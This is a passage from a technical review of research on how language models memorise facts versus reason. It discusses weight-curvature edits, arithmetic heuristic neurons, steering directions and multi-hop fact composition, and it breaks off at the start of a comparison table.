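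For trivia questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. For GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, it was not statistically significant, but the models' written solutions tended to resemble the correct ones more closely when related phrases were common in the training data. Wang and colleagues infer that models recall more on simple factual questions and generalise more on problems that require reasoning.

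The result for trivia is informative, but the one for mathematics is weak. The study's main models, from the Pythia family, solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so there was little successful reasoning to explain. The study also defines generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so a model that gave random probabilities would count as generalising even if it never solved a problem.

### Training on procedures before text

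Influence scores are estimates, and frequencies give only correlations. Researchers get better evidence of cause by changing the training data and observing the result. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses this approach to check whether particular data affects how particular circuits form. Another group used it to test whether training on bare procedures helps a model learn other things.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences produced by simple algorithms. In some, every opening bracket had a matching closing bracket, as in ([{}]). In others, the model had to sort a list or remove repeated items. The sequences contained no facts about the world, so a model could learn procedures from them but not the answers to trivia questions.

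Some of this training helped small models with quite different tasks. In one, the model read 30 pairs of symbols and had to return the partner of a given symbol. Its accuracy was about 10% without the extra training and 98% after training on brackets. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the training sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed the pattern, so the models had learned something from the structure of the sequences.

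After training on about 2 million tokens of procedural data, a model needed only 55% as much web text to reach the same loss as a model without that training. The figure was 67% for code and 86% for mathematics, which used about 10 million procedural tokens. A model with 124 million weights solved some short programming problems after procedural training, while an otherwise identical model without it solved none, even with 80 attempts at each.

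This result adds to the finding by Ruis and colleagues that the influential documents mostly showed how to solve the same kind of problem. Matching brackets is not a worked example of looking up a symbol's partner, so what a model learns from one procedure can help it with another. The result also counts against a version of the foundation account in which a model must store facts before it can learn to reason.

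An earlier paper by members of the same group, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), offers some support for the separation account. The researchers combined parts of two small models. They took the attention layers, which move information between tokens, from a model trained to remove repeated items, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, from a model trained on a different procedure. After further training, the combined model did well at looking up symbols, sorting and two kinds of addition, while each original model did poorly on at least one of these tasks. The different procedures had therefore left useful structure in different parts of the network. The experiment separated one skill from another, but did not test whether recall of facts is separate from reasoning.

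The tasks were also elementary, and Jiang and colleagues' largest model had only 1.3 billion weights. Much of the benefit for larger models was in predicting text, which depends on grammar and facts as well as reasoning. For ordinary language, keeping only the feed-forward layers from the procedural training worked best, although many researchers think these layers store facts and the procedural data contained none. The training may have prepared the layers to store facts later, which would fit the reverse account. But the models that kept these layers also did better on grammar tests, so the gain may have had little to do with facts.

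## Separating recall from reasoning inside a model

If recall and reasoning are distinct mechanisms, as the separation account holds, researchers should be able to disable one and leave the other working. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that they can. The team removed part of the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Afterwards the model could recite very little of the training text it had memorised, but its scores on logic tests hardly changed. Its arithmetic became much worse, which raises the question of whether arithmetic is a form of recall.

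### Loss curvature

The researchers, who work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used loss curvature to choose what to remove. The loss is low when a model predicts text well. A graph of the loss against the value of one weight forms a valley, and training has brought the weight to the bottom. A small change to the weight raises the loss a lot if the valley is narrow, but only a little if it is broad. Near the bottom, changing the weight by d raises the loss by about ½cd², where c is the curvature. If d is 0.5, the loss rises by about 1 when c is 8, but by only 0.01 when c is 0.08.

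A step can also change many weights at once in fixed proportions. Researchers call each such combination a direction.

Merullo and colleagues looked for memorised text in the directions where the loss is flattest, because they averaged its curvature over a large sample of text. For a single memorised example, earlier studies found that the loss is sharply curved in some directions, since a small change to the weights can make the model lose the exact text.

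Suppose the sample has 1,000 passages. A direction that the model uses for a rule of grammar might have a curvature of 2 for every passage, and so an average of 2. A direction that it uses only to recite one passage might have a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999, which gives an average of 0.1. Averaging therefore makes directions that serve a single example look flat compared with directions that serve many.

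An average of this kind describes the model as a whole and may be a poor guide to any one example. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures curvature in image generators with respect to the images rather than the weights. Average curvature indicated how much a model had memorised, but the curvature of a single image did not predict well whether the model would copy it.

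### Removing the flat part of the weights

The full table of curvatures, the Hessian, is as impractical here as it is for influence functions. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each matrix of weights separately:

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]

F is an estimate of the curvature table for one matrix. The vector a is the activity that enters the matrix, and g is the gradient at its output, which measures how small changes there affect the loss. E is the average over the sample. A records which inputs tend to be active together, and G records the same for the gradients. ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies the whole of A.

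For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table has a trillion entries, while A and G together have two million. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same approximation for nearly the opposite purpose, confining new edits to low-curvature directions so that they do little harm to a model's existing abilities.

Merullo and colleagues estimated A and G by running the model on about 20 million tokens. They then split A into independent input directions, each with a strength μ, and G into independent output directions, each with a strength λ. Pairing an input direction with an output direction gives one component of the weight matrix, and the average curvature of that component is λ × μ. They ranked the components by this product, kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

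For example, suppose the two values of λ are 4 and 1, and the two values of μ are 3 and 1. The four components then have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first component accounts for 60% of the total, so the procedure removes the other three.

Merullo and colleagues made this edit in three of the model's 32 layers, changing only two feed-forward matrices in each. They chose the layers by trying different combinations on memorised passages, so the method still needed some examples of what the model had memorised.

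To measure recitation, they collected passages the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. On passages they had not used to choose the layers, the edit cut exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Given the start of the first Harry Potter novel, the edited model placed Privet Drive in London. It could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution, perhaps because so many documents repeat it.

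The same method gave a clearer result in an image classifier that the researchers had trained with random labels on 10% of the images. After the edit, the network gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Like the addition models that Du and colleagues trained on false sums, the classifier had kept a general ability that the memorised errors concealed.

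### What the edited language model could still do

Merullo and colleagues gave the edited language model other tests, which they grouped by the skill required. Its scores were 95–106% of the original model's on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics.

The table gives some of the individual scores. It also includes BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns which weights to switch off, using examples of the text a model should forget.

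| Test | Original model | After the curvature edit | After BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Completing historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Puzzles about who is lying | 82.4% | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
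| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

The trivia scores fit the separation account well. After the curvature edit, the model's score fell by 13.2 percentage points when it had to supply the facts itself, but by only 4 when it could read them. The model lost some of the knowledge stored in its weights but kept most of its ability to use information in the prompt.

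Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by only a few points for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for companies and their chief executives. This would be expected from averaging the curvature, since little of the text in any sample uses a rare fact. The ranking of relations from rare to common was only approximate, because it came from a model with different training data.

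The evidence that reasoning survived is less solid than the range of 95–106% suggests. On some of the logic tests in the wider results, the original model scored close to chance. It scored 34.8% when tracking three objects that people swap, where guessing would score about 33%, and 54% when judging whether arguments were valid, where guessing would score 50%. The model therefore had little ability on these tests for the edit to remove. The puzzles about who is lying are more informative, because the model scored far above chance both before and after the edit.

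The improvement on true-or-false expressions is also doubtful. The edited model gave 12 more correct answers out of 250, and the example that Merullo and colleagues present as better reasoning contains two mistakes. The expression was "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The edited model grouped the terms in the wrong order and treated "not (True)" as true. It still reached the correct answer because its last step joined the result to "False" with "and", which always gives false.

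The abilities that an edit harms depend on which weights it removes. BalancedSubnet suppressed recitation of training passages almost as well as the curvature edit, but did much less harm to arithmetic and to answering trivia from memory. It harmed other abilities instead. Accuracy in choosing the sentence with the correct order of adjectives fell from 77.2% to 58.8%, compared with 72.8% after the curvature edit. These results count against the more general objection that recall may simply be more fragile than logic, so that any damage to the weights would harm it first.

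Curvature may not have been the best guide to those weights. Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit, which splits each matrix by the size of its components without using any data. It cut recitation to 3.0% on training passages and 17.5% on quotations, about the same as the curvature edit. Their benchmark tables do not cover this edit, so they don't show whether it spares logic in the same way.

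The experiment also tests only half of what the separation account predicts. The researchers disabled much of the model's recall while leaving its logic largely intact, but they did not disable its logic while leaving recall intact. The same result could occur if recall depended on reasoning but reasoning did not depend on recall, as the reverse account holds.

### Whether arithmetic is recall

One of the word problems shows how the edit affected arithmetic. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total. The original model wrote that Charleston has 4 × 20 = 80 and Toulouse has 2 × 80 = 160, then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model wrote the same steps but gave the sum as 220.

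The edited model still planned how to solve the problem and got two easy multiplications right, but it failed at the last step. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised arithmetic problems with their answers, which the edit removed along with other memorised text. Or it may calculate the answers using weights that are useful for little else. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but studies of how models do arithmetic favour the second.

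In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They ran each problem while replacing one component's activity with its activity on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. They judged a component important if this changed the answer's probability a lot. The important components together accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the strength of the correct answer. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were needed.

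Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions whose results lay between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range slightly more likely. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. Such rules can combine to single out an answer. Suppose one rule makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers that end in 8, and a third for answers below 165. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, is made more likely by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this "a bag of heuristics".

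The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons by type of heuristic, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that matched the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the matching problems because other heuristics also supported the right answer. In a second model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

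This is neither a look-up table nor the method taught in schools. A neuron that responds to a whole range of results cannot be storing any one of the about half a million additions of whole numbers with answers up to 1,000. But the rules are imperfect. When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, it had plenty of matching neurons, but they gave slightly less support to the correct answer than in problems it got right.

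Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as memorised rules. The rules can apply to sums that did not appear in training, so using them counts as reasoning in the sense used here, though it is unreliable. All four models represent numbers up to some limit as single tokens, and a model that reads digits one at a time might work differently.

Anthropic's tracing of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows more directly how stored facts can enter a calculation. The path that computes the last digit of 36 + 59 contains a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This feature makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The model has in effect memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and it combines this fact with a rough estimate of the sum.

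The same feature is active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year, 1995. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9 and the volume number ends in 6, so the year of publication ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. If the model had simply stored the citation, replacing the feature should have had no effect. The result fits the foundation account, because the model used a memorised digit fact in a general calculation.

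Other models also reuse the same parts in different settings. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that neurons in three Llama 3 models largely implemented the same heuristics whether a problem appeared in symbols, words or code, although the match was weaker for division. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism for both ordinary addition and calculations with months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, for instance, the model could add 8 and 6 and then convert 14 to February.

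Researchers still disagree about how models do addition. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent the amount to carry as a continuous quantity and round it, rather than choosing between separate cases. If so, a small change to the weights could push that quantity past a rounding threshold and make the answer wrong without removing any stored fact.

The loss of arithmetic in the edited model is weak evidence that arithmetic is recall. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is useless for most text, so the weights it depends on may look as flat on average as those that store a single passage. Merullo and colleagues accept that the flat components could contain precise and sophisticated structure, such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, rather than memorised material. Their edit separates weights that the model uses widely from weights that it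 uses rarely. Simple logic relies on the widely used weights, while recitation and some kinds of reasoning rely on the rarely used ones.

Arithmetic may not begin as recall either. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found the heuristics at every stage they checked. On average, the heuristics that lasted until the end accounted for 79% of the total contribution from heuristics at each earlier stage. There was no sign that the heuristics had replaced a memorised table. However, the model could already do arithmetic at the first stage they checked, step 23,000 of 143,000, so it might have used a table before then.

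### One direction for reasoning and recall

Besides a model's weights, researchers can look for the separation in its activity, which changes with every question. In each layer, this activity represents a token as thousands of numbers. Hong and colleagues searched for a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across these numbers, that is strong when a question calls for reasoning and weak when it calls for recall.

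GPT-4o first scored each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning), and human ratings of a sample agreed closely with these scores. Questions above 0.5 went into a reasoning group, together with school mathematics problems. The rest went into a recall group, together with factual questions such as those in PopQA.

For each layer, the researchers recorded the activity at the last token of every question, just before the model began to answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

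r = (average activity on reasoning questions) − (average activity on recall questions)

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), r would be (2, −1). A question's position along r indicates which group it resembles. In Llama3-8B, this position had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's scores. Programming tasks, which call for both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the groups. The direction also separated the two groups across different subjects and languages.

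To test whether the direction affects the answers, Hong and colleagues steered the models along it. While a model processed a question, they added α × r to its activity in one layer, with a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for recall questions. They chose the size of α using separate questions. The table gives the accuracy of two of the four models before and after steering.

| Questions | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-9B |
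|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning group | 24.2% → 33.5% | 29.2% → 44.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, recall group | 41.1% → 48.3% | 37.5% → 50.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 49.0% → 53.1% | 61.9% → 63.5% |
| Facts (PopQA) | 33.4% → 35.6% | 29.2% → 30.3% |

The gains were smaller in the other two models, and Mistral-7B gained nothing on a multilingual set of mathematics problems.

Steering in the wrong direction for a task usually lowered accuracy. A negative α reduced accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, the altered school mathematics problems, but raised it on the recall group of MMLU-Pro. This result fits the separation account better than the weight edit did, because a single adjustment made reasoning worse and recall better. However, it does not show that either mechanism can work without the other. An adjustment can improve one task at the expense of another even if both use many of the same parts of the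 model, and Du and colleagues found that the circuits for recall and reasoning often overlap.

Steering may also have raised scores by helping some models to respond properly to a question rather than to reason better. Before steering, OLMo2-7B solved only 11.5% of GSM8K in these tests, whereas Merullo and colleagues measured 67.5% for what appears to be the same model. The prompts Hong and colleagues used evidently brought out only part of what the model could do.

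Hong and colleagues collected 184 questions that Llama3-8B had answered incorrectly and whose position along the direction did not match GPT-4o's label. Steering towards the labelled side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. But accuracy could not have fallen, because the model had failed every question, and any disturbance might change some wrong answers into right ones. Measuring how much the direction itself contributed would require a comparison with an equally strong push in a random direction.

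*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found a direction in a model's activations from which a simple probe could read a problem's difficulty. Steering along this direction had no more effect on the shape or length of the model's reasoning than steering along a random one. The model represented difficulty, but its reasoning apparently did not depend on that direction.

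### Mechanism or type of question

The direction might track how a model answers or only what kind of question it has received. Hong and colleagues built it from labels for the questions, which do not record how the model answered them. A model could have memorised the answer to a mathematics problem or worked out a fact it did not remember.

An example from Hong and colleagues shows why recall and reasoning are hard to separate. Llama3-8B was told that a sound wave of frequency f travels through air at speed v, and was asked for the speed of a wave of frequency 4f. It first answered v/4, after an argument about wavelengths. When steered towards recall, it correctly answered v and explained that the speed of sound in air does not depend on frequency. Hong and colleagues treat this as a recall question that the model had overthought, but applying a general principle to a new case is also reasoning,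 so the example fits either label.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (August 2026) measured how easily mathematics problems can be told apart from factual questions without looking inside a model. It used 200 of each, similar in length, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B. A classifier that only counted the words in each question was 96% accurate. Inside the model, a single direction classified 99.75% of the questions correctly, as did a probe that could use all 1,024 numbers in the model's activity. The two kinds of question use such different vocabulary that a direction could separate them without reflecting any difference between reasoning and recall.

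The study also compared the model with a version further trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The researcher recomputed the direction for the trained model and measured the cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average across layers was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. One might expect less change if the direction were a stable switch between two mechanisms. The new direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly.

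The change of direction matters for DiRL, a training method that uses the original direction as a fixed guide during reinforcement learning. The guide could still be useful early in training, and the study did not test whether the method works. The change also does not establish that the model now reasons differently. Training altered much of the model's activity, so the whole representation may have rotated while the computation stayed the same. The researcher compared only one small model with one trained version of it and did no steering.

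The best evidence that the direction tracks a mechanism comes from two sets of questions of the same type. GSM-Symbolic uses problems from GSM8K with different names and numbers, so a direction that only reflected the type of question should affect both sets equally. When Hong and colleagues steered the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell further on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Slight steering raised accuracy a little on GSM8K. They infer that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could answer from memory. Alternatively, the models may have been less reliable on the altered problems, so that any disturbance would have lowered accuracy more there.

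A stricter test would keep the type of question constant and compare problems a model recalls with problems it works out. Xie, Huang and colleagues came close to this with Knights and Knaves puzzles. Their classifier used Llama3-8B's activity to distinguish recalled puzzles from reasoned ones, with an AUC of only 0.70. *Beyond Fixed Directions* reported an AUC of 1.00 for distinguishing mathematics problems from trivia questions. Noisy labels lower the puzzle score, but the contrast suggests that much of the clean separation between mathematics and trivia is due to the type of question.

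## Memorised facts: when a model can combine them and when it cannot

Many questions need both recall and reasoning. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", for example, a model has to recall two facts from its weights and combine them. On the foundation account, reasoning operates on memorised material, so a model that has memorised both facts should have what it needs to answer. In experiments, some models combine such facts, while others state each fact correctly but cannot answer the question that joins them.

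### Why the order of retrieval matters

Suppose a model has to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing any steps. The prompt does not mention John Lennon, so the model must recall that he performed the song before it can recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity.

The model's layers work in a fixed order. If layer 10 holds the fact about "Imagine" and layer 20 holds the fact about Lennon's spouse, the model can retrieve Lennon and then Ono. If the order of the two facts is reversed, the model retrieves Lennon only after it has passed the layer that holds the fact about his spouse. A chain of thought avoids this problem because once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of its input, and the model starts again from the first layer.

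Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if models spread facts evenly over their layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance. If order were the only problem, accuracy should therefore be around 50%, not near zero.

A right answer does not prove that the model took both steps. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could answer "the United States" because her name often occurs near it, or because it is a common answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have occurred together in the training data. Other researchers avoid the problem by training models on invented facts.

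### How a general method replaces memorised answers

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle", giving 40,000 atomic facts in all. The researchers combined pairs of these into inferred facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" give "Barack's wife was born in 1964". Each model trained on all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones. It then had to complete inferred facts it had not seen, without writing out any intermediate steps.

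In the main run, the training data contained 7.2 inferred facts for every atomic fact used to build them. After 14,000 training steps, the model completed over 99% of its training examples correctly but had never got more than 9.2% of the new inferred facts right. After about 50 times as many steps, it got almost all of them right. This is grokking, the delayed generalisation that other researchers had seen in modular addition.

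To find out what had changed, the researchers replaced activity at particular points in the network and checked whether the answer was different. When the model had just memorised its training data, the researchers could already read the bridge entity (Michelle) from the activity in layer 5 of 8, but changing that activity had little effect on the answer. The model had probably linked the whole question directly to "1964". With further training, the answer came to depend on the bridge entity. The lower layers retrieved Michelle, and the upper layers used that result to retrieve the year.

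Wang and colleagues explain the switch by how much each circuit has to store. The memorising circuit has to store all 40,000 atomic facts and about 274,000 inferred ones, or about 314,000 facts. The generalising circuit has to store at most two copies of the atomic facts, one for each step, or 80,000 facts. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the circuit that stores less. The model generalised sooner when weight decay was stronger, as the explanation predicts.

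The ratio of inferred to atomic facts should matter for the same reason, since each extra inferred fact gives the memorising circuit more to store but adds very little to what the generalising circuit must store. Raising the ratio did speed up generalisation, whereas adding more entities at the same ratio made no real difference. At a ratio of 18, the model got 96.7% of the new inferred facts right before it had finished fitting its training data. However, a higher ratio also leaves fewer new facts to generalise to. By a rough count, 38,000 atomic facts can form 722,000 inferred facts, and a ratio of 18 puts 684,000 of them in the training data, leaving only 38,000.

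These results support the version of the foundation account in which reasoning operates on stored facts, because the general method works by retrieving two facts. They give less support to the idea that reasoning grows out of memorised answers, because the model seems to have replaced its direct links from questions to answers rather than built on them. At a high ratio, it also hardly went through a separate period of memorising.

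### Facts that the model had never combined

The researchers had kept 5% of the atomic facts out of every inferred fact in the training data, so the model saw them only on their own. It learned these facts but could not combine two of them, even after 2 million training steps. It could still find the bridge entity, but the second retrieval failed because the upper layers held no copy of the second fact, as nothing in training had required one there.

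The same kind of model did not have this problem when it compared two entities, for example by age. It again needed long training, but it could then compare entities using facts that had never been part of a comparison during training. A model can look up both ages at the same time, in the same layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. Its difficulty with two-hop questions therefore lay in using one retrieved fact to find the next.

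In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues withheld the ages and other attributes of some entities from the training data. They included only comparisons between these entities and others whose attributes were given. The model compared pairs of entities with missing attributes correctly 99.3% of the time, and it had inferred most of the missing values. A model's weights can thus store conclusions as well as facts stated in the training data.

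If the missing second copy is the obstacle, a model that runs through the same layers twice should overcome it. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this with a looped transformer, whose output goes back in as input for another pass. The network had four layers, and the training data had the same proportions as in the main run of Wang and colleagues. With a single pass, it failed to combine facts it had seen only on their own. With two or more passes, it learned to combine them, though only after it had mastered new combinations of the other facts. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers, never learned to combine them.

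Looping does not always work this well. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a looped network's accuracy on two-hop questions stayed far from perfect, especially for facts it had never combined in training. This may be partly because its training data contained only two inferred facts for each atomic fact used to derive them.

### Facts learned by rote

Pretrained models already understand words such as "mother", so they may need less training to use new facts. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) first made a model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, memorise invented facts in a form that had no meaning for it, such as "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", where X was a new token that always stood for the same relation. The model saw 100 such facts for each of five relations, and went through the full set 20 times.

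The researchers then fine-tuned the model on half of the facts in plain English, with questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" After one pass, the average probability it gave to the right answer for the other half rose from 0.18 to 0.79. Unrelated questions about the same people did not bring out the memorised names. The model had apparently learned what X meant and could apply this to everything it had stored under X. It could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the fine-tuning was only in English.

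For facts about authors, eight passes over a single fact in one wording were enough for the model to correctly answer 76% of questions in other wordings. More thorough memorisation also helped. With 50 examples, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three passes over the meaningless lines, 89% after six and 98% after 20. The rise from 35% to 89% is unsurprising, because after three passes the model could recall only 48% of the facts even in their original form.

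This shows that facts learned by rote can become flexible knowledge, but answering a reworded question is still recall. The evidence that rote learning helps reasoning is weaker. Wu and colleagues taught the model that A is the mother of B and that B studied at C, then asked where A's child studied. Accuracy was 14% without rote learning of the first fact and 36% after 20 passes. But it was also 14% after 5, 10 and 15 passes, and on a multiple-choice version, 20 passes gave the same accuracy as 15. When the prompt contained both facts, the model answered 95% of the questions correctly, so it could usually do the reasoning.

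### Facts that a model knows but cannot use

Balesni and colleagues found an even starker failure when they fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 couples, the training data also included two-hop questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without worked steps. The test used 243 other couples. The models could recall the separate facts about these couples and could usually combine them by writing out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

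Llama still failed when the researchers trained it to store facts about marriages in its lower layers and facts about birthplaces higher up, so storing the facts in the wrong order was not the only cause. They suspect that a model represents Hay differently when she is the answer to a question than when she is the subject of one, so it cannot use the result of the first retrieval to start the second. The training data may also have contained too few two-hop questions. It had 0.5 per atomic fact, compared with 7.2 in the main run of Wang and colleagues.

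Llama did better when both facts about a couple were in the same training document. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because Russ and Showing then occur together and the model can link them directly. A further experiment rules out such a direct link. The researchers trained Llama on the fact that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, likes the programming language Scala, and asked who created her favourite language. Llama had already learned who created Scala during pretraining, and no text could have mentioned him together with Nadia. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It had learned only about 65% of the real-world facts, so it could not have scored much above 65%.

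Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one familiar fact made such a difference, but the work on grokking suggests a possible reason. Facts about Scala probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, and some of those contexts required the model to infer that the subject was Scala. The model may therefore have stored those facts where a second retrieval can reach them.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, looked for facts that a model has stored in the wrong place. They fine-tuned six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on biomedical and academic facts that were mostly new to the models, such as that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models memorised at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5–18% of questions that chained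 two of them, such as which drug targets a protein expressed in embryos.

The models scored much higher, at 77–98%, when they had to find what two facts had in common, such as the protein that carries two given drugs. But the answer to these questions was the same one the model had memorised for each fact, so it could succeed by recall alone.

The researchers then copied the internal activity for the entity in a question from one layer of the model to another, which added no new information. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on the chained biomedical questions from 12.4% to 50.4%, while copying activity from an unrelated fact raised it only to 19.4%. The most effective copies went into the middle layers, from either earlier or later ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the facts in layers that suffice for direct recall but did not pass them to the layers that combine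 facts. The researchers chose the layers that worked best, so 50.4% is an upper limit on what this copying can achieve.

The researchers argue that the facts stay there because training stops changing the model once it can recite them. Unlike the data in the grokking experiments, the training data contained no two-hop questions, so nothing rewarded the model for making the facts usable. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that pulled the activity in a middle layer towards that in a later one, accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% in two Llama models. Recall of the separate facts did not suffer.

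Location cannot be the whole explanation. A chain of thought should make it irrelevant, yet Qwen2.5-7B scored only 39.0% on the chained questions when it wrote out its steps. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained did well with written steps, but their training had included worked examples.

### Facts learned in only one direction

A model may also fail to use a single fact when the question reverses it. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse after finding that models trained on "A is B" often could not answer "What is B?". In an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

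The effect is smaller in recent models but has not disappeared. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of original-direction questions about facts it had stored, and 74% of reverse questions. When the questions were multiple-choice, none of the 13 models in the study did clearly worse on the reverse questions. The researchers infer that models store the link in both directions and that the difficulty lies in recall. That does not quite follow, because a fact stored in one direction would be enough to answer a multiple-choice question. If the options include Oasis, for example, a model can start from the band and check where the band first played.

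Training can partly remove the limitation. Wu and colleagues had a model memorise who was whose mother, then trained it on the reverse questions for some of the pairs. Its accuracy on reverse questions about the other pairs rose from 0% to 26%. When the prompt contained the original facts, accuracy was 100%. A model can evidently reverse a fact in its prompt much more easily than one it has memorised.

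### Recent models and real-world facts

General pretraining teaches models to combine facts without written steps, but apparently only at a large scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with questions about people's birth years. Every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-step version, but most did little better than guessing on the two-step version. Only models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% on the two-step version, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

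The largest commercial models do better on facts they learned in pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models without chain of thought on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He chose subjects so unrelated that a model was unlikely to have memorised the answer, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 34%, and no model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's chain of thought cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly, and he says there is a small chance that some of it went undetected.

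He also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts each step might need. When he repeated the tables and the question in the prompt, the model answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly. These models therefore seem to have more trouble retrieving facts from their weights in sequence than following the chain. The models were also better at recalling several numbers and adding them than at making the same number of hops, which fits the contrast between comparison and composition in the grokking experiments.

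A later model can combine more facts. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on 24 questions, which they had to answer without a chain of thought. One group of questions was about the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, and asked which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in his surname. Subramani made the question longer by describing Belgrade less and less directly.

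| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
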